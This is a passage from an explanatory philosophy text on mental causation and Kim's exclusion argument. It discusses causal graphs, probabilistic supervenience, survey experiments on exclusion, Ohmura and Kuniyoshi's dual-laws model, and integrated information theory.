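Sales of ice cream and suntan lotion rise and fall together. A graph with only these two variables would need an arrow between them, which would be a mistake. If we add the weather, which affects both, the first rule no longer requires that arrow and the second rule removes it.

A graph that contains both a mental variable and its base has a similar problem. The two are strongly correlated, but neither causes the other, and there may be nothing else that explains the correlation. Gebharter, and later Stern and Eva, therefore let some arrows represent supervenience instead of causation. In 2017 Gebharter argued that the graphs then support Kim's view. Roughly, once we know the exact state of the neurons, we learn nothing more about the arm by learning that M holds, so we can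 delete the arrow from M to the arm.

For our three neurons, the reasoning also works in reverse. Once we know that M holds, knowing which neurons are on doesn't help us predict whether the arm moves. We could therefore keep the arrow from M and delete the one from the neurons, and the graph would still obey both rules. We have reason to prefer the arrow from the neurons only if their exact state affects something that M doesn't determine, such as how fast the arm moves. In a real brain it probably would, but then we are explaining a more detailed effect than whether the arm moves.

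Stern and Eva object that Gebharter's argument relies on disputable assumptions about which variables belong in the same graph and what a missing arrow means. A missing arrow may mean only that M adds no information in a graph that already includes its base. If we draw a graph without the neurons, we need the arrow from M to the arm. The rules seem better suited to finding causes among separate things than to deciding whether a thing or its base is the real cause.

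### If the base fixes only probabilities

Gebharter and Sekatskaya's own solution is to weaken supervenience. They still require every mental state to have some physical realizer, and they require different mental states to go with different probabilities of physical states. But they let one physical state realize more than one mental state. Their example has two mental states, which we can call pain and itching, and four equally likely physical states:

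| Physical state | Probability of pain | Probability of itching |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | 75% | 25% |
| *p*₂ | 50% | 50% |
| *p*₃ | 25% | 75% |
| *p*₄ | 0% | 100% |

Mental states are still correlated with brain states here. Someone in pain has a 50 per cent chance of being in state *p*₁, compared with 10 per cent for someone with an itch. But an intervention could now replace the pain with an itch while the brain stayed in *p*₁. Changing M no longer requires changing P, so the argument above fails at its second step.

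They compare this with how philosophers' views of causation changed. Until the eighteenth century, philosophers generally assumed that causes necessitate their effects, but many now accept causes that only make their effects more probable. They suggest that supervenience could be loosened in the same way and still serve its purpose of anchoring the mind in the physical world. Carl Craver had considered a similar relation and thought it possible, but neither well motivated nor helpful.

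The looser relation makes the "no change" claim false, which is a serious loss because that is the claim most people wanted supervenience to secure. Gebharter and Sekatskaya say that non-reductive physicalists can accept the looser relation because every *thing* would still be physical. But two physically identical people could then have different experiences, which Jackson's definition of physicalism rules out.

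The looser relation also fails to explain how the woman's pain makes her walk to the freezer. If the state of her brain is enough to move her legs, replacing her pain with an itch while her brain stays the same would leave her legs moving as before. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this. We must then either give up closure or say, as the autonomists do, that mental events cause only other mental events.

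### Asking people about exclusion

Kim said that the exclusion problem arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, tested whether people without training in philosophy share this understanding. They used examples about invented plants and rocks on a distant planet instead of minds, because many people may be dualists.

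In one story, lizards that eat plants called yorgis develop arteritis, a harmless condition in which small tears form in their arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis are made of heavy "alpha" molecules, which bump against the artery walls and crack them. Others read that there are two kinds of yorgi, one made of alpha molecules and the other of pointed "beta" molecules, which tear the walls in a different way. Everyone then read about a lizard that ate a yorgi made of alpha molecules and developed arteritis.

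In the first experiment, 68 people had to choose whether the plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it consisted of alpha molecules. If Kim is right, being a yorgi should look less like a cause when yorgis come in two kinds, since it then cannot be the same property as having alpha molecules. But people clearly preferred the molecules when there was one kind of yorgi and showed no clear preference when there were two.

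A forced choice can't show whether people think that one cause excludes the other, so the second experiment also let its 322 participants say that both answers were true. The third experiment, with 218 participants, used two kinds of yorgi that led to two kinds of arteritis, and asked separately about the arteritis and about the tiny holes that made it up in this case. The table gives the answers of people who read about two kinds of plant or rock, answered a question containing the word "cause", and had agreed that the thing was nothing more than an assemblage of its molecules or particles.

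| Effect | Both | Only the molecules or particles | Only the kind of plant or rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: arteritis or, for the rocks, a buzzing sound | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Experiment 3: arteritis | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Experiment 3: tiny holes | 28% | 64% | 8% |

For the arteritis and the buzzing, most people in every group accepted both causes. Wording made little difference. When the second experiment asked what "physically produced" the effect, 77 per cent of the corresponding group still chose both, so the result does not depend on people taking "cause" to mean mere dependence. The results give List and Menzies only limited support. People were more likely to choose the kind alone when it had two possible bases, but only a minority did so.

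Most people said that only the molecules caused the tiny holes, which fits Kim's view better. They may have noticed that being a yorgi fails Menzies's first conditional, without thinking that causes at different levels compete. Being a yorgi did not guarantee holes in that story, because the other kind of yorgi stretched the arteries instead. When there was only one kind of yorgi, 81 per cent of the corresponding group accepted both causes even for the holes.

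Blanchard and colleagues point out that their participants were all online workers in the United States, and that each kind of plant or rock had at most two possible bases, whereas pain may have a great many. No survey could show that the exclusion principle is false. But Kim called the principle virtually true by definition. If it were, most people who understand the word "cause" should have found it odd to accept both answers. They did not, so the principle needs an argument, which Kim's appeal to ordinary understanding does not supply.

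## Formal models that give the higher level causes of its own

Another way to answer Kim would be to describe a system exactly and point to something its higher level does that its base does not. Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, engineers at the University of Tokyo, have tried to do this because they want a theory in which consciousness affects behaviour. In *Why Consciousness Should Explain Physical Phenomena* (2025), they argue that if small-scale laws explain everything, all large-scale phenomena are epiphenomenal. Like Sperry and Steward, they hope to model mental causation on a whole's effect on its parts. In their *dual-laws model*, the higher level follows a law of its own.

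### When the higher level adds nothing

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, begin by defining what they want to avoid. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the base at time *t*, *v*(*t*) the state of anything else that matters, such as the surroundings, and *X*(*t*) the higher-level state. *X* is an epiphenomenon if a rule, *p*, gives the next state without mentioning *X*:

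*x*(*t* + 1), *v*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*x*(*t*), *v*(*t*))

and if *X* supervenes on the base, so that some function *b* gives its value at each moment:

*X*(*t*) = *b*(*x*(*t*))

It might seem that *X* would escape this definition if the base responded to it. Their first lemma rules this out. In a slightly simplified form, the proof is:

1. Suppose the next state depends on *X* as well, so that *x*(*t* + 1), *v*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*x*(*t*), *v*(*t*), *X*(*t*)).
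2. By supervenience, *X*(*t*) = *b*(*x*(*t*)), so we can write *b*(*x*(*t*)) in place of *X*(*t*).
3. The right-hand side is now *p*(*x*(*t*), *v*(*t*), *b*(*x*(*t*))), which depends only on *x*(*t*) and *v*(*t*). We can call this rule *p′*(*x*(*t*), *v*(*t*)).
4. This has the form in the definition, so *X* is an epiphenomenon.

Suppose that neuron 1 will be on at the next moment if and only if the higher-level state M holds now. In state 011, M seems to switch neuron 1 on. But M holds whenever at least two neurons are on, so we can restate the rule as "neuron 1 will be on if at least two neurons are on now", which doesn't mention M.

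The algebra is correct, but "epiphenomenon" seems the wrong word. The lemma shows that we can leave *X* out of our description, which is weaker than showing that *X* has no effects. Melting wax doesn't respond to smoke, but neuron 1 does respond to how many neurons are on, and M is just the fact that at least two are on. We could likewise replace the voltage in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations with the charges on either side of the membrane, and the voltage would still open the channels.

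Ohmura and colleagues consider a similar objection, that living things respond to large-scale quantities such as temperature and acidity. They answer that these quantities have no autonomy and so cannot explain how an agent starts an action. That may be true, but something can have effects without being autonomous.

### Two functions and a choice of equation

The lemma applies unless something at the higher level can change while the base stays the same. In the dual-laws model, the higher-level entities are functions, each turning an input into an output. Which function a network of neurons computes supervenes on the neurons' states and connection strengths. We can combine several functions into an equation, and a list of labels, called an *index sequence*, determines which equation applies.

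Suppose *X*₁ doubles its input and *X*₂ multiplies its input by five. Applying both, written *X*₁*X*₂, multiplies the input by ten. The *error* of an equation is its left-hand side minus its right-hand side, so for an input of 1:

- *X*₁ = *X*₂ has an error of 2 − 5 = −3.
- *X*₁*X*₂ = *X*₂ has an error of 10 − 5 = 5.

Switching from the first equation to the second changes the error from −3 to 5, although both functions stay as they were.

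Feedback then adjusts the base until the error is zero. Let the base consist of two connection strengths, *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 5, the numbers the two functions multiply by. Suppose feedback can change only *x*₁, and each step moves it halfway to the value that would make the equation true.

| Equation selected | Error at the start | *x*₁ over the first three steps | Where *x*₁ settles |
|---|---|---|---|
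| *X*₁ = *X*₂ | −3 | 2 → 3.5 → 4.25 → 4.625 | 5 |
| *X*₁*X*₂ = *X*₂ | 5 | 2 → 1.5 → 1.25 → 1.125 | 1 |

The same base therefore develops in opposite directions depending on the index sequence. Ohmura and colleagues call a change in the sequence a *supervenient cause*. Feedback transmits this change to the base. Separate laws govern the base and the changes in the sequence. The sequence changes more slowly than the base, so that feedback has time to settle.

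Ohmura and Kuniyoshi suggest that index sequences could play the part of beliefs and desires, and that the second law plays the part of the "I" that starts an action. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) also connects the two laws with the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking adjusts the functions to fit the equation, while slow thinking chooses a different equation. In the example, the error of −3 could disappear because *x*₁ rises to 5, or because the system replaces the equation *X*₁ = *X*₂.

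Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, give consciousness itself a more indirect role. They propose that it arises only while the feedback is running, and that it then affects the base by shifting attention, which changes the index sequence. They take no position on felt qualities considered in isolation, so even if their model is right, it does not explain how the felt pain in an ankle could make someone go to the freezer.

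### Where the index sequence is stored

The index sequence passes Woodward's test of independent fixability because any sequence can occur with any pair of connection strengths. We can intervene on the sequence without directly changing the base, whereas we cannot intervene on M without directly changing the three neurons. But we can do this with the sequence only because it does not supervene on the base, as Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge. Something that supervenes on a base cannot vary while the base stays the same. The functions do supervene on the base but, unlike the sequence, add nothing to it.

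A thermostat's dial is similar. Its setting does not supervene on the state of the heater, and turning it creates an error that the heater then runs to remove, but nobody would call the dial a higher level of the heater.

The functions also remain epiphenomena by the definition above, because *v* can stand for anything outside the base. If we include the index sequence in *v*, the next state of the base depends only on *x* and *v*, and we can replace *X*₁ and *X*₂ as before.

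That leaves the sequence as the only cause of interest, and a brain would have to store it somewhere. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi assign the job of changing it to a separate neural circuit. If *y*(*t*) is the state of that circuit and of whatever stores the sequence, we can run the lemma again on a larger base:

1. The next state of *x* depends on *x*, on *v* and on the error.
2. The error depends on the functions, the index sequence and the input. The functions supervene on *x*, the sequence supervenes on *y*, and the input is part of *v*.
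3. So the next state of *x* depends only on *x*, *y* and *v*.
4. The next state of *y* depends on *y*, and perhaps on *v*.
5. A single rule therefore takes *x*, *y* and *v* from each moment to the next, without mentioning functions or sequences.

In the example, a memory cell could hold 0 for the first equation and 1 for the second. The complete state (2, 5, 0) then leads to (3.5, 5, 0), and (2, 5, 1) leads to (1.5, 5, 1). With the cell included in the state, the sequence is also an epiphenomenon by their own definition.

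They could reply that the sequence is identical to the memory cell's state, rather than merely supervening on it. This would be a good reply, and the sequence would then have all of the cell's effects. But this would only be a case of one part of the brain acting on another, which Kim never denied.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi have a reason to think their model involves more than a dial and a heater. They call a cause *intrinsic* only if the system it comes from and the system it affects share physical parts that the causal relation needs. The networks that appear in the equation are the same ones that feedback alters, whereas a dial and a heater share no parts. This difference makes the model an interesting account of how a system might adjust itself, but it doesn't give the higher level a causal contribution of its own. The shared parts are the networks, and the first lemma already covers what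 their functions contribute. The only further contribution comes from the circuit that selects the equation, and the two levels do not share that circuit.

### Closure and the choice of labels

Ohmura and colleagues say that their model preserves causal closure, and that Kim, as Mayr also argued, confused closure of the physical with closure within one level. They are right that the connection strengths alone do not determine how they change. No physicalist expects them to, just as no one expects a heater's current state to determine its future when someone can turn the dial. Closure requires a physical cause somewhere, and the selecting circuit is one. The model is therefore compatible with closure, but only because the supposed higher-level cause has a physical state that changes the connection strengths.

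A few months later, *Causal Stance* gave a different account, in which closure fails. Earlier physical states determine all later ones if we read the model's equations as physics. But if we read them as claims about causes, we can distinguish the law for the index sequence, which the paper classifies as mental, from the law for the networks, which it classifies as physical. "Physical" states then depend partly on "mental" ones.

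But *Causal Stance* also says that the mental level includes extra physical entities that select and order the functions, and that its dualism is only a way of describing things. Closure fails in this sense only because the paper does not count some neurons as physical. We could make it fail just as easily by calling the visual cortex mental and the rest of the brain physical. The direction of causation doesn't justify the labels either, because turning a dial affects a heater and the heater doesn't turn the dial, yet both are ordinary physical objects.

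Ohmura and Kuniyoshi also say that Kim's argument does not apply to their model, because he considered a single supervening entity and their higher level contains several. But the number makes no difference, because if *x*₁ fixes *X*₁ and *x*₂ fixes *X*₂, then *x*₁ and *x*₂ together fix both, and Kim could apply his argument to the pair. Ohmura and colleagues themselves say that the functions would be epiphenomena if the index sequence never changed.

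The model changes what counts as the higher level but leaves Kim's exclusion argument intact. The index sequence doesn't depend on the neurons it affects, so those neurons don't threaten to exclude it as a cause, but the neurons that store it do. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi themselves write that they do not challenge Kim's argument.

### What the June 2026 paper concedes

In June 2026 the same group went further in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), which discusses systems whose own internal causes affect them. They consider a mechanism *F*, which turns causes into effects, and the variables that make it up, roughly as gears make up a clock. They argue that if *F* supervenes on a variable *u*, we should not suppose that *F* also causes changes in *u*, because *F* cannot change unless *u* does. With a cause, we should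 be able to change it without its effect changing as part of the same act. They conclude that no loop can consist only of supervenience and causation.

This is a large concession from people who wanted wholes to act on their parts. It may be larger than necessary, since even Kim found nothing circular in a whole affecting its parts at a later time.

Ohmura and colleagues try to restore the loop by requiring *F* to consist of at least two variables that we can manipulate independently. Suppose that *F* multiplies its input by *u* + *w*, with *u* = 1 and *w* = 2. If *u* and *w* swapped values, *F* would still triple its input, so it does not supervene on *u* or on *w* alone. But it cannot change unless at least one of them changes, so it supervenes on the pair, just as M supervenes on three neurons that can switch independently. Ohmura and colleagues also allow a single variable to be a list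 of numbers, in which case (*u*, *w*) could count as one variable and their own argument against loops would apply to it.

### Integrated information theory

The Tokyo group looked for something the higher level could add to its base. According to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, the base does not compete with the higher level at all. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) use the theory to argue that people, not their neurons, cause their willed actions.

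The theory starts from experience and sets out what a physical system must be like to account for it. One requirement is unity, since nobody experiences the left and right halves of a room separately. The theory therefore assigns each set of units, such as neurons, a number called φ, which measures how much of the set's causal power over itself would be lost if we divided it at its weakest point. Among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest φ exists *intrinsically*, or for itself. Suppose φ is 0.2 for neurons 1 and 2, 0.8 for neurons 1 to 3, and 0.5 for neurons 1 to 4. Then the set of three exists intrinsically, but the smaller and larger sets do not, and neither does any single neuron in it.

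The argument about causation then runs as follows:

1. To exist physically is to have causal power, which means being able both to affect things and to be affected.
2. A unit can contribute its causal power to only one intrinsically existing thing, because otherwise the same power would count twice.
3. In a conscious brain, a large set of neurons has the highest φ. The structure of its causal powers is identical with the person's experience.
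4. So the experience exists intrinsically, and the individual neurons do not exist in addition to it.
5. Only what exists intrinsically can properly be a cause.
6. So when someone decides to raise her hand, her decision causes the movement and her neurons do not.

Tononi and colleagues accept Kim's idea that one cause excludes another but reverse his result: "Decisions exclude micro causes." They also accept that any difference in experience goes with a difference in the neurons, but they regard the neurons as something a researcher observes and manipulates to work out what exists. For Tononi and colleagues, whether a higher-level cause excludes its base depends on which of the two exists. List and Menzies also allowed a higher-level cause to exclude its base, but they made this depend on which of the two makes a difference to the effect.

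This defence of mental causes gives up the comparison with wheels. According to the theory, a wheel, a flower and a human body all lack intrinsic existence, so the wheel does not properly cause the flower's destruction. Tononi and colleagues likewise deny that a rock properly causes the damage when it rolls downhill into an empty car, although they allow that it is useful to say it does. They also describe a computer of 117 logic gates that exactly simulates a system of four gates. The small system has a φ above zero, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. They therefore deny that digital computers as currently built can properly cause anything, however intelligently they behave. They preserve mental causation by treating the mind as an exception, much as Merricks accepted that persons exist but denied that baseballs do.

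They also grant that a good enough simulation of someone's neurons could predict her choices before she made them, but they reply that predicting a choice is different from causing it. If a single push starts two identical rows of dominoes at once, the fall of the third domino in one row predicts the fall of the fourth in both rows but causes only the one in its own row.

The dominoes illustrate the distinction well but do not help with neurons. Nothing connects one row to the other, whereas motor neurons connect to muscles, and stimulating them makes an arm move. The theory relies on experiments of this kind, because calculating φ requires knowing how each unit responds when someone changes the state of the others. The neurons therefore have the causal power that the theory's first step requires for existence. The theory excludes them only because of its second step, which forbids counting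 the same power twice.

That step needs a better defence. We can avoid counting the displaced water twice without denying that the statue or its copper exists. Someone who rejects Kim's exclusion principle has as much reason to reject this one. Someone who accepts it may wonder why this one should favour the whole over its units, when all the evidence for the whole's powers comes from what the units do to each other. *Integrated Information is not Causation* (Sánchez-Cañizares, 2023) likewise argues that the theory's causal structures do not defeat causal reductionism.

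Tononi and colleagues propose to test their view by comparing four ways of moving a hand: by reflex, by magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex, on a sudden urge, and after deciding which charity should receive a donation. They predict that only the last two movements will begin within the set of neurons that has the highest φ, and that the considered decision will involve a larger part of its causal structure. These results would help show where voluntary actions start, but someone who thinks that neurons cause actions could make the same predictions, since a careful decision presumably involves more neurons acting on one another than an urge does.
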